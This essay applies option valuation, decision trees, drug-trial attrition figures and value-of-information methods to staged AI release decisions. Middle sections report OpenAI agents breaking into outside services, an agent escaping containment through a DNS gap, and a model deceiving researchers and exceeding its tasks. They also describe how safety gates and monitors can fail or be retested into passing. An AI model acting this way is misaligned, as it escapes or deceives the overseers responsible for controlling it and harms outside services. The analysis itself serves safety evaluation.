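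Another answer is to stop claiming that the result is a market price. Huang and Oosterlee use the project's expected growth and a discount rate chosen for the project. *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation* (2018) uses decision trees and the decision maker's own tolerance for risk. Both methods still include the value of the right to stop, but the result depends on the analyst's judgement. For an AI release, the shares of software companies might serve as a traded stand-in for the revenue. But no traded asset tracks the harm a dangerous model would do to outsiders, so that part of the calculation has to rest on judgement anyway.

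### Adding the chance of technical failure

A drug can fail because the market for it shrinks or because it does not work. Early compound-option models included both risks in the volatility. This describes technical failure poorly, because a failed trial ends the project rather than reducing the drug's value by some percentage. A second 2011 paper by Cassimon and co-authors, *Incorporating technical risk in compound real option models*, separates the two risks. Commercial value still rises and falls as in Geske's formula, but each stage also has its own chance of technical success.

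With two stages, call the chance of technical success p₁ in the first and p₂ in the second. The holder learns each result before making the payment that follows. The formula becomes

value = p₁p₂ S e^(−qT₂) N₂(a + σ√T₁, b + σ√T₂; ρ) − p₁p₂ X₂ e^(−rT₂) N₂(a, b; ρ) − p₁ X₁ e^(−rT₁) N(a)

The holder makes the first payment after only one success, but makes the second payment and receives the asset only after both. The threshold S\* also rises, because what the first payment buys may still fail.

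A common shortcut is to value the project as if it could not fail and then multiply by the overall chance of success. This overstates the value, because the firm also pays for the early stages of projects that fail later. Cassimon and co-authors give the example of a six-stage drug project that would be worth 264.8 million without technical risk. Its overall chance of success was 16.5%, so the shortcut would give 43.7 million. The full formula gives 32.6 million, or 22.6 million after subtracting the initial research cost.

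They also reduced the project to two stages so that Geske's original formula would fit. One version treated everything up to the end of phase 2 as a single commitment of 58.3 million. This removed several chances to stop, so the project's value appeared negative even though the science and the market had not changed.

The formula assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the next. That assumption can easily fail for AI tests, since a model that hides a behaviour from one test may hide it from another. The running illustration avoids this problem by defining gate two's 80% as the share of dangerous models it catches among those that gate one missed. The calculation requires this share, which is harder to estimate than a test's ordinary catch rate.

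Separating the risks also shows which of them can justify simply waiting. Hauschild and Reimsbach point out that market uncertainty usually shrinks with time, but technical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the outcome of a phase 2 trial, does not.

### When more uncertainty lowers the value

A standard result in option theory is that greater uncertainty makes an option more valuable, because the holder gains if the asset does very well and can walk away if it does badly. *Evaluating pharmaceutical R&D under technical and economic uncertainty* (2011) finds that both kinds of uncertainty raise the value of a drug project. Concluding from this that a less understood AI model is more valuable would be a serious mistake.

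Huang and Oosterlee show that the effect of uncertainty on a project's value depends on its direction. Their basic two-stage drug project is worth 15.44. They then add sudden jumps in its value during clinical trials, at an average rate of 0.3 a year. With mostly upward jumps, the project is worth 45.57. With mostly downward jumps of the same spread, it is worth 7.70. Jumps widen the range of outcomes in both cases, but they also change the average. The upward jumps raise expected growth from 5% a year to about 15%, and the downward ones turn it into a decline of about 1%. The rule that more uncertainty makes an option more valuable holds only if the average stays the same, and new information about danger usually changes it.

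In the running illustration, raising the chance of danger from 10% to 20% makes the lab less sure whether its model is safe and lowers the value of the two-gate sequence from 69.3 to 57.7. If the chance stays at 10% but the harm from a dangerous release is equally likely to be 500 or 2,500, instead of a certain 1,500, the value stays at 69.3. The average harm is the same, and the lab learns the actual harm only after release, when it can no longer cancel it. A lab willing to accept a lower average return to avoid the worst case would value the sequence less under this added uncertainty. If the limited release revealed the size of the harm in advance, the uncertainty could raise the value.

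Rare extremes also make the sequence hard to value, because the usual measure of volatility captures little about them. *Economic returns of research* argues that the standard option formula fails even for ordinary research, where a few enormous successes account for much of the return. It compares valuing research to valuing insurance against disasters, except that the extremes in research are gains instead of losses. A dangerous model can cause disasters, so the comparison with insurance applies to it directly.

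### Testing the method on a biotechnology company

In *Valuation of a Biotechnology Firm*, Kellogg, Charnes and Demirer tested these methods on Agouron Pharmaceuticals, an American company. When their study period began in mid-1994, Agouron had no product on the market, but it had two cancer drugs in phase 1 and an HIV drug, Viracept, in preclinical research. They valued each project separately, allowed for the partners' shares, added the results and divided by the number of shares and warrants.

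They used industry averages for the inputs, with success rates far more generous in phase 3 than the FDA's rounded figures.

| Stage | Cost, $ million | Years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2.2 | 1 | 60% |
| Preclinical | 13.8 | 3 | 90% |
| Phase 1 | 2.8 | 1 | 75% |
| Phase 2 | 6.4 | 2 | 50% |
| Phase 3 | 18.1 | 3 | 85% |
| FDA review | 3.3 | 3 | 75% |

An approved drug had a 60% chance of being average, with peak sales of $66 million a year. It had a 10% chance of falling into each of the other four categories, which were "dog", below average, above average and breakthrough. A breakthrough would have peak sales of $1.3 billion a year.

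With these inputs, and ignoring interest, a firm committed to all six stages would spend $46.6 million. A firm that stops at the first failure would expect to spend $18.8 million, or 60% less. Aryal and colleagues' estimate of the saving, about 74%, is too high because their rough calculation leaves out the late-stage costs of the many drugs that go through phase 2 or phase 3 and then fail.

Kellogg and colleagues valued the projects in two ways. One was a decision tree with eleven endpoints: failure at one of the six stages, or approval followed by one of the five levels of sales. They multiplied the value at each endpoint by its probability and added the results, which gave a value of $805,000 for a newly discovered molecule.

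That figure is the small difference between large gains and large losses. Moving one percentage point of probability from "breakthrough" to "average" would reduce it by $751,000. A valuation of an AI release is likely to be just as sensitive, but to the probability of a rare disaster rather than a rare breakthrough.

Their other method was a binomial lattice, a grid of possible future values. For Viracept, they started from the present value of its expected sales profits and multiplied it each year by either 1.300 or 0.769. Working backwards, they averaged each pair of neighbouring values, with a weight of 0.573 on the higher one, and discounted the result at the Treasury rate of 7.09%. They then multiplied it by the chance of technical success wherever a stage ended and subtracted that year's cost. They replaced any negative result with zero, since the firm would stop development. They also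 added the option to develop a follow-up drug, but it made little difference.

| Date | Decision tree, $ per share | Lattice, $ per share | Share price, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1994 | 4.31 | 4.51 | 5.63 |
| October 1994 | 5.70 | 5.87 | 5.63 |
| June 1995 | 7.17 | 8.51 | 11.81 |
| June 1996 | 10.26 | 10.44 | 19.50 |
| December 1996 | 15.05 | 15.45 | 33.88 |

Both methods gave close estimates in October 1994, when Agouron announced that Viracept would enter phase 1. By December 1996, when the company announced that it was applying for approval, both estimates were more than 50% too low. Viracept had by then become an unusual drug. Political pressure for HIV treatments was intense, and Viracept went from the start of phase 2 to launch in slightly less than two years, compared with eight in the model. Its sales passed $400 million in its first full year.

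Kellogg and colleagues then shortened the last two stages to a year each, raised their success rates to 90% and made high sales more likely. The tree's value was then 19% above the share price in June 1996 and 16% below it in December. They chose these changes after learning how well Viracept had done, so the better fit is weak evidence that the method works. It does show that the error came mainly from the inputs, because changing them moved the December value by more than $13 a share, while switching from the tree to the lattice moved it by 40 cents.

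León and Piñeiro (2004), in *Valuation of a Biotech Company*, valued the Spanish firm PharmaMar with a more elaborate simulation. It treats sudden failure as a separate random event whose likelihood depends on the phase. It also assumes that the firm learns the true cost of finishing a phase only by spending money on it. León and Piñeiro found that the right to abandon a drug is worth more in preclinical research than in clinical trials. This is a reason for an AI lab to set real gates early, before most of the spending and exposure.

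### When the option holder does not bear the loss

Geske developed his formula partly to value company shares. Shareholders of an indebted company hold something like a call option: they can pay the debt and keep what remains, or let the company fail and lose only their stake. *Geske compound options*, part of the documentation for the merton software package, treats the shares of a firm with two debts due on different dates as a call on a call. Extra risk can make such shares more valuable because the lenders bear the worst losses.

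The same reasoning applies to an AI lab whose model could do more damage than the lab could pay for. Suppose the lab in the running example collects the whole benefit of a release but can lose at most 200 if the release goes wrong.

| Plan | Value with all harm counted | Value to a lab that can lose at most 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −50 | 80 |
| Gate one only | 62 | 75 |
| Both gates | 69.3 | 71.9 |

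For the lab, the plans rank in the opposite order. Immediate release is the worst plan for everyone together but the best for the lab, and each gate makes the lab worse off. Even with correct arithmetic, an option formula that uses only the lab's own profits and losses would give immediate release the highest value.

This is a strong objection to using option values taken from a company's accounts or share price to decide on a release. Aryal and colleagues similarly say that their figures measure a drug's market value and leave out its health benefits to society. The remedy is to do the calculation twice, once with all the harm included, to show whether the release should go ahead, and once with only the share of harm the lab bears, to help predict what the lab will want to do. If the two results support different decisions, the lab's leaders should not be the only people who decide.

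### When a decision tree is better

For most gates in a staged release, a plain decision tree works better than Geske's formula. The central question is whether the model is dangerous, and the evidence comes as test results on particular dates. A tree can represent both directly. It can also include a harm of 1,500 to outsiders, which doesn't fit naturally into Geske's formula because the asset price S can never fall below zero.

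Testing may also change what the lab eventually releases. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that conventional option models treat safety testing as a fixed cost that doesn't change the payoff, and instead uses a payoff that improves with research time. In a tree, the analyst only has to change the payoff on the later branch.

A tree is also easier to check than a formula that uses a bivariate normal distribution. A safety team that disagrees with the 90% catch rate in the illustration can change it and redo the sum in a minute, but few of its members could rework the formula. Hauschild and Reimsbach cite a survey of large drug and biotechnology companies in which only about a quarter of research managers used option analysis, and complexity and lack of transparency were among the main obstacles.

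Trees have weaknesses too. They reduce a continuous range of outcomes to a few branches, and they grow quickly as an analyst adds stages. For longer sequences, Kellogg and colleagues recommend influence diagrams, which show each decision and each uncertain fact once, with arrows marking the dependencies between them. They give the same answer as the tree.

A decision tree also treats harm as a chance event, although attackers choose what to do. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, attacks become more frequent as the model available to both sides improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. If attackers would respond to the release plan itself, the analyst needs a game-theoretic model to estimate the harm before adding it to the tree.

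An option formula or lattice is useful when commercial value is the main uncertainty, that value will change considerably before the next decision, and a comparable asset trades on a market. An example is a lab deciding how much to pay now for the right to expand a service in three years. A lattice can also be used with a decision tree. The lattice estimates what general release will earn, and the tree combines that estimate with the chance that the model is dangerous and the error rates of the tests.

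## Estimating how often a model should fail each gate

Every branch of a decision tree needs a probability, but an AI lab has few past releases from which to estimate one. Drug companies have records of tens of thousands of attempts to develop drugs. Their failure rates can't simply be applied to AI models, but how researchers calculated them shows how much a failure rate depends on what counts as a candidate and as a failure.

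### What drug attrition figures measure

Attrition is the share of candidates stopped at a gate or across all gates. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used records of 185,994 trials of 21,143 compounds between January 2000 and October 2015. It counted each use of a drug against one disease as a separate candidate, which gave 41,040 industry-sponsored development paths. The trade association BIO and two data firms had studied 7,455 programmes between 2006 and 2015. The two studies' success rates differ most in phase 2.

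| Step | Wong and colleagues | BIO study |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 58.3% | 30.7% |
| Phase 3 to approval | 59.0% | 49.6% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 13.8% | 9.6% |

*Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* calls phase 2 the "killing ground" based on the BIO figures. In Wong and colleagues' data, the success rate in phase 2 is only slightly lower than in phase 3. They think the difference between the two datasets may come from how they treated missing records. If a drug appeared in phase 1 and phase 3 but had no recorded phase 2 trial, they assumed it had passed phase 2. The older method misses such successes. When Wong and colleagues applied the older method to their own data, the overall success rate fell from 13.8% to 6.9%.

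Unfinished projects also distort the rates. Multiplying the three phase rates in the first column gives 22.8%, well above the reported overall rate of 13.8%. A drug that had passed phase 1 and was still in phase 2 when the data ended counts as a phase 1 success, but the overall calculation leaves it out. Projects that fail usually end sooner than those that win approval, so leaving out unfinished projects lowers the overall rate.

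The choice of denominator matters even more in *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs*. Of 261 cancer drugs that entered human trials in the United States between 2007 and 2017, 27 won approval, companies withdrew 7, and 227 were still in development or had an unknown status. The success rate is 10% if we count all the drugs, or 79% if we count only those with a known outcome.

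Newer data come slowly because drugs take so long to develop. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review, gathers failure rates from 25 publications, but they cover drugs only up to 2017. The largest sample has 21,143 compounds, the same number as in Wong and colleagues' sample.

Success rates also vary widely between kinds of drug. Wong and colleagues found an overall success rate of 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. For cell and gene therapies, *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* uses MIT estimates of a 10.8% chance of approval from phase 1, 16.0% from phase 2 and 44.1% from phase 3. An AI lab should likewise estimate separate failure rates for a cheaper version of an existing model and for an agent that works alone for days.

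### Why late failures are expensive

Drugs that do well in early safety trials can do no better than average in later trials of whether they work. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, nearly 90% of drugs discovered with AI complete phase 1, compared with 40 to 65% historically, but their phase 2 success rate is about 40%, which is typical. Critics reply that most of these drugs act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. So a high pass rate at the first gate may be due to easy candidates, and it is weak evidence of how many will pass the next gate.

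Published estimates of the cost of a new drug average $704 million but range from $318 million to $2.8 billion, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Totals like these usually include spending on drugs that failed. The consultancy IQVIA's *A new look at R&D productivity* calculates how many drugs must enter each phase to produce one approval, then multiplies that number by the cost of the phase. The table below does the same with the BIO success rates and the phase costs that Kellogg and colleagues used for Agouron. Those costs date from the 1990s, so the proportions matter more than the totals. The table omits interest and the cost of FDA review.

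| Phase | Drugs entering per approval | Cost per drug, $ million | Cost per approval, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 2.8 | 29.1 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 42.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 18.1 | 36.5 |
| Total | | 27.3 | 107.6 |

Three-quarters of the money is spent on drugs that fail. For each approval, about one drug fails in phase 3. If a better test had stopped that drug in phase 1, the company would have saved the $24.5 million it spent on phases 2 and 3, or 23% of the total, with no change in the overall failure rate.

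But the early test has to be accurate. If it stops a drug that would have won approval, the company saves the same $24.5 million but must spend another $107.6 million, on average, to find a replacement. One such mistake loses more money than three correct early stops save. These sums understate the case for failing an AI model early, because an early stop also spares outsiders the harm a later stage could cause.

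### AstraZeneca's overhaul

In 2011 the drug company AstraZeneca changed how it chose projects. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010 and named five things to get right: the target in the body, the tissue, safety, the patients and the commercial potential. The company also encouraged "truth seeking", meaning that teams should look for reasons to stop a project as well as to continue it.

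Between 2005 and 2010, 4% of the company's drug candidates got from selection to the end of phase 3. Between 2012 and 2016 the figure was 19%. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* gives an industry average of 6%.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the overhaul achieved. AstraZeneca acted after a bad period, and results often improve after one even if nobody changes anything. Other companies may have been improving too: in Wong and colleagues' data, the success rate for cancer drugs rose from 1.7% in 2012 to 8.3% in 2015. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that AstraZeneca's data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that new biology would be a harder test. Everyone who wrote the evaluation worked for AstraZeneca and held shares in it.

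Five years is also too short to follow most drugs from selection to the end of phase 3, so the 19% probably combines the results of different drugs in different phases. And a company can raise its success rate by attempting only easy projects. The number of useful medicines per dollar would be a better measure. Similarly, an AI lab should judge a new gate by how much harm and how much benefit it prevents, not by its pass rate.

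### AI models that labs stopped or delayed

There is no register of AI models that failed a safety gate. The cases below are those that became public in 2025 and 2026, through lab announcements or other means.

| Date | Model | Stage | What the lab did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o update | General release | Withdrew it within days | The previous version returned |
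| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | Before publishing the weights | Postponed it for more safety tests | OpenAI published it in August |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Deep Think | Before general release | Held it back for extra testing | Subscribers got it a few weeks later |
| By July 2026 | OpenAI's long-running model | Internal deployment | Suspended access | OpenAI rebuilt the safeguards |
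| August 2026 | OpenAI's latest models | Training | Announced a two-week pause | Training resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's most capable models | Training | Paused for 11 days | Training resumed with extra network barriers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Before general release | Held it back | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

The table leaves out the June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the government ordered or requested them. Anthropic has also delayed a training run. OpenAI has the most entries, possibly because it has more failures, has stricter gates or is more willing to publish.

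GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example of a model that a lab stopped for good. On 28 September OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) followed the *Wall Street Journal* in calling it a cancellation, and reported that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

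Both descriptions are defensible. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October and published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on 17 November, so it dropped one version but delayed a stronger Astra by several weeks at most. Drug researchers settle the same problem with a rule. Wong and colleagues counted a programme as stopped if nothing followed within 360 days of phase 1, 540 days of phase 2 or 900 days of phase 3. AI models become outdated much faster, so a sensible rule would count a version as stopped once the lab releases its successor, and separately record how long users waited for the new capability.

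The value of a release plan depends on whether a failed gate delays a release or ends it. In the running illustration, every stop is final, but a lab that can repair a model and release it seven weeks later loses only seven weeks of benefit and the cost of the repair. Judging by the public record, a lab should expect delays of weeks far more often than permanent stops. None of these cases shows a lab permanently giving up a capability on safety grounds.

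The July case also concerned persistence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. Each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI then built new tests from these incidents and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. The two cases are a reason to assume a higher chance of failure for a model trained to work longer without help, though they are too few to calculate a rate.

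### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One cause was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

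Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs, and eWeek reported that the company had given no restart date.

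During the pause, OpenAI isolated risky jobs more strictly and removed shared services that an attacker could exploit. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Under its new rule, staff were expected to pause a job if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. OpenAI said the security work as a whole had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

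The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents that had accessed government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked it to the agent that had reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, as did OpenAI's November account. That agent had used a gap in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI investigated and then added two independent layers of blocking.

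The escape is evidence of how well the August repairs worked. OpenAI had said it designed the new network controls so that one compromised job or service could not reach the internet by itself. A month later, one misconfiguration was enough to allow limited access. The expanded monitoring caught it quickly, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, and its own rule set a limit of 30 minutes. TechSpot reported in its headline that the kill switch failed, so the delay may have been due to a technical fault rather than reluctance to stop the job.

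### What a stop rate can and cannot reveal

OpenAI released at least nine models in the GPT-6 family between early September and late November 2026, counting the specialised Cyber and Rosalind models, and held back one. That gives a stop rate of one in ten, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45%. The interval assumes that the models are independent, but several probably share training and safeguards. The choice of period also biases the estimate, because it includes the best-known stop. If OpenAI dropped other candidates without announcing it, there were more than ten attempts.

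Knowing the rate exactly would still not show how dangerous the released models are. Gate one in the running illustration stops 18% of candidates, half of them safe:

share stopped = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18

The first product is the share of models that are dangerous and caught by the gate, and the second is the share that are safe but stopped by mistake. Other combinations give the same 18%. Each row below assumes that the gate catches 90% of dangerous models.

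| Dangerous share of all candidates | False alarm rate | Share stopped | Safe share of stopped models | Dangerous share of models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.5% | 18% | 90% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 50% | 1.22% |
| 20% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 2.44% |

Models that pass are ten times as likely to be dangerous in the last row as in the first. To learn which row describes its gate, the lab has to investigate the models it stops and find out how many were really dangerous. If it repairs a stopped model without investigating it, it loses the best available evidence about the gate.

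### Why models might rarely fail

If a gate worked as in the illustration, the chance that 20 independent candidates would all pass at the first attempt would be 0.82²⁰, or about 2%. A lab with such a record should conclude that something differs from the illustration, and each possible explanation would leave different evidence. Its models may be safer, it may have repaired them before the recorded test, or the gate may not bind, meaning the lab would release a model whatever the result.

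| Explanation | First test results | What outside testers find | What happens to release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models are safe | Nearly all pass | Few serious failures, even with new methods | Dates rarely move, because nothing needs fixing |
| The lab repairs models until they pass | Many fail, then pass after a recorded change | Few failures in the final version | Dates slip when repairs take longer |
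| The gate does not bind | Some fail, and the lab releases them unchanged or lowers the pass mark | Failures that the lab already knew about | Dates hold even after bad results |

The most useful record would be a log of every attempt at a gate, with the first result, any change to the model or its safeguards, and the pass mark in force at the time. Without it, no one can tell whether a lab repaired a model or just retested it until it passed by chance. A dangerous model with a 10% chance of passing one test has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests, even if the lab changes nothing. A repaired model should therefore also pass new tests that the lab did not use to guide the repair.

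A lab can also check the gate directly by submitting a model it has trained to misbehave, without telling the reviewers. If that model passes, the gate is weak. If the reviewers recognise the flaw but approve the release anyway, finding a flaw is not enough to stop a release.

For OpenAI, the public evidence fits repair best. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, less than four weeks later. GPT-6.2 Astra also has the Critical rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The top rating therefore leads to stronger safeguards rather than a permanent stop. This can be reasonable, but the gate's reliability then depends on how well those safeguards are tested.

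OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that a gate can bind. The company gave up a model it had planned to sell, and announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference. But it did so during a training pause and a day before AI executives met President Trump, so the case is weaker evidence of how the company would act without public attention. The missed 30-minute limit in September is evidence against gates binding. Published first results would resolve much of this uncertainty, and until labs provide them, an outside judge should not treat a low failure rate as evidence of safe models. People inside a lab have another reason for caution, because teams tend to continue projects they have invested in.

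### What a clean record proves

Suppose a lab has made 20 comparable releases without a disaster. If each release has a chance r of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − r)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

So a disaster rate of nearly 14% per release is still compatible with the record. At any higher rate, a run of 20 clean releases would have less than a 5% chance. The 14% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the likely rate.

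| Releases without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If every release so far has been clean, the upper bound on the share of released models that are dangerous is roughly 3 divided by the number of releases. In the running illustration, 0.26% of the models that pass both gates are dangerous. Bringing the upper bound down to that level would take more than 1,100 clean releases.

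A clean record can still help distinguish between explanations. Suppose that every dangerous model in the illustration causes a visible disaster once it reaches general release. The chance of 20 clean releases would then be 12% for a lab with no gates, 78% with only gate one, and 95% with both gates. The record is therefore moderate evidence that the lab has a working gate, but almost no evidence that the second gate adds anything.

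Real release records provide weaker evidence than these calculations imply. Newer models can do more damage than older ones, so early releases may not be comparable to them. Releases that share safeguards may also share a flaw, in which case 20 of them provide much less evidence than 20 independent trials. Some harm takes months to appear, so the absence of harm from a model released last week is little evidence that it is safe.

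Lesser incidents are more frequent than disasters, so a lab can learn from them sooner. A record that counted only disasters after general release would leave out the Hugging Face break-in. For each stage, a lab should keep separate counts of containment failures, successful misuse and harm to outsiders, along with the number of models and hours of use in which they could have occurred. It can use these counts to see whether safeguards are improving well before anyone could estimate the disaster rate. Converting the counts into a disaster rate would require knowing how many lesser incidents occur for each disaster, which is a guess because the record contains no disasters yet.

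## Working out what another test or another month is worth

A lab that is this unsure of its failure rates can always find another test to run. Each test takes money and time, so the lab needs to know what the result would be worth. This is called the value of information, and it is the expected gain from deciding after the test instead of before it.

### Perfect and partial information

Let NB(a, θ) be the net benefit of action a when the unknown facts are θ. For a release, a could be "release" or "stop", and θ is whether the model is dangerous. The expected value of perfect information is

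EVPI = E[maxₐ NB(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)]

This is Fisher's formula for the value of waiting, with a perfectly reliable test in place of the wait. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* treats the EVPI as an upper limit on the expected gain from any new information. A lab can therefore reject a test that costs more than the EVPI without knowing how accurate it is.

A real test gives a result x that is only partly reliable. Its worth is the expected value of sample information:

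EVSI = Eₓ[maxₐ E[NB(a, θ) | x]] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)]

Here the lab sees the test result, updates its estimate of the danger and picks the best action. The outer average covers all the results the test might give.

In the running illustration, a lab that can only release to everyone or stop would stop and gain 0. With perfect information, it would release the 90% of models that are safe and gain 100 from each, so perfect information is worth 90. With gate one alone, the lab gains 62 after the gate's cost of 5, so the gate's test is worth 67 before that cost.

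The same numbers can be used to value a better test. Raising sensitivity by ten points would stop the 1% of models that are dangerous and still pass. Each of these causes a net loss of 1,400, so stopping them would add 14. Lowering the false alarm rate by ten points would release another 9% of models, all safe, and add 9. Together, the two improvements would make the test perfect and raise the value from 67 to 90.

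### When a test is worth nothing

Suppose one action, a\*, is best whatever the test finds. The first term of the EVSI is then the average of E[NB(a\*, θ) | x] over all results, which is E[NB(a\*, θ)]. The second term is the same, so the test is worth nothing, however accurate it is or interesting its results are.

In the illustration, general release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 100/1,500, or 6.7%. A test has value only if at least one of its results would move the lab's estimate across that threshold. The table applies the test from gate one to models with different starting chances of danger.

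| Chance of danger before the test | Best choice without it | Value of perfect information | Value of gate one's test, before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | 7 | 0 |
| 2% | Release | 28 | 15.4 |
| 6.7% | Either | 93.3 | 74.7 |
| 10% | Stop | 90 | 67 |
| 20% | Stop | 80 | 44 |
| 40% | Stop | 60 | 0 |

If a model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous before the test, failing raises that chance to only 4.3%, so the lab would release it anyway. If the chance before the test is 40%, even a model that passes is too risky to release. Perfect information would be worth 60 in that case, so the lab needs a more accurate test.

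A test must also be accurate enough to change the lab's decision. At a 10% chance of danger and a 10% false alarm rate, a test that catches fewer than 42% of dangerous models is worth nothing, because the lab would still not release the models that pass. Improving a test from 20% to 40% therefore adds no value for this decision. Each percentage point above 42 adds 1.4 to the test's value.

All these values assume that the lab acts on the result. If the lab would release the model regardless, even a perfect test is worth nothing to the decision.

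### Claxton's argument about medical treatments

Medical researchers usually ask whether a new treatment beats the old one by a statistically significant margin. Claxton (1999), in *The Irrelevance of Inference*, argued that a health service should ignore significance when choosing between treatments and pick the one with the highest expected net benefit, because waiting for significance deprives patients of health they could have gained. Uncertainty matters to the separate decision of whether more research is worth its cost.

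Suppose a new treatment has a 70% chance of bringing $300 more net benefit per patient than the old one and a 30% chance of bringing $200 less. On average it brings $150 more, so the health service should adopt it. Perfect information would remove the 30% chance of losing $200, so it is worth $60 per patient. If the decision affects 10,000 future patients, no trial is worth more than $600,000.

The approach has had some practical influence in Britain. REF's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, a case study for the national assessment of university research, cites two pilot studies and funding from several health bodies. The case study describes work at York, Claxton's own university, so it is not neutral.

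Claxton's argument rules out two common shortcuts for an AI lab: releasing a model because a test found no significant sign of danger, and holding one back because it has not been proven safe. Even when a test finds no significant sign of danger, a small chance of a very large harm can outweigh the benefit of release.

But the two questions can be answered separately only if the health service can later reverse a decision to adopt. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug after a bad trial, but research done after a lab publishes a model's weights can't change the decision to publish. The lost value of that research counts against publishing, like the lost option in Pindyck's factory example.

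### The price of delay

*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, a paper on chemical toxicity testing, calculates the value of an imaginary test that is perfect and instantaneous. Real tests take time, so their results must also be worth the delay.

A model that has passed gate one has a 1.22% chance of being dangerous, and immediate general release is worth 81.7. A perfect test would raise that value to 98.8. No further test can therefore add more than 17.1, and any delay that reduces the value by more than about 17 is too long.

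A test as accurate as gate two would add 8.7 if its result were immediate. The delay loses 9.4 on average, so a sealed test with the same accuracy and delay would not quite be worth running. The limited release is still worthwhile because partners get 9.6 of net benefit from the model while the lab learns.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Delaying an AI model's release leaves time for outside research but postpones what the lab can learn only from use. Economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions partly because they assume different kinds of learning. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) contrast two such models in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, which favours delay. In a 2024 model by Gans, society learns by adopting the technology, which can justify faster adoption as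 long as adoption is reversible.

Guerreiro and colleagues build the case for an intermediate step, a trial on a limited number of users. Their model has two periods, one developer and a population of N households. If expected benefits already exceed expected harms, the developer should release to everyone in the first period. Otherwise each early user causes an expected loss, but may also produce information for the second period. A trial with μ₁ users has a chance (μ₁/κ)^α of producing that information, where κ is the number of users that guarantees it and α is between 0 and 1. The best trial size is

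μ₁ = κ × min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1}

Λ is the expected later gain per person from deciding with the trial's evidence, relative to the expected loss from one more user now, adjusted for the relative weight of the two periods. If α is one half, a trial with κ/4 users has an even chance of being informative, and halving Λ cuts the best trial to a quarter of its size.

Developers in the model run trials that are too large, because they ignore most of the harm to others and are more optimistic than the public. A tax equal to the harm done would correct this if everyone agreed about the risks, but it fails when the developer is optimistic and expects to pay little. A tax that adjusts for the developer's beliefs gives developers a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator can do better by limiting the size of the trial and then using the results to decide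 whether to approve or withdraw the product.

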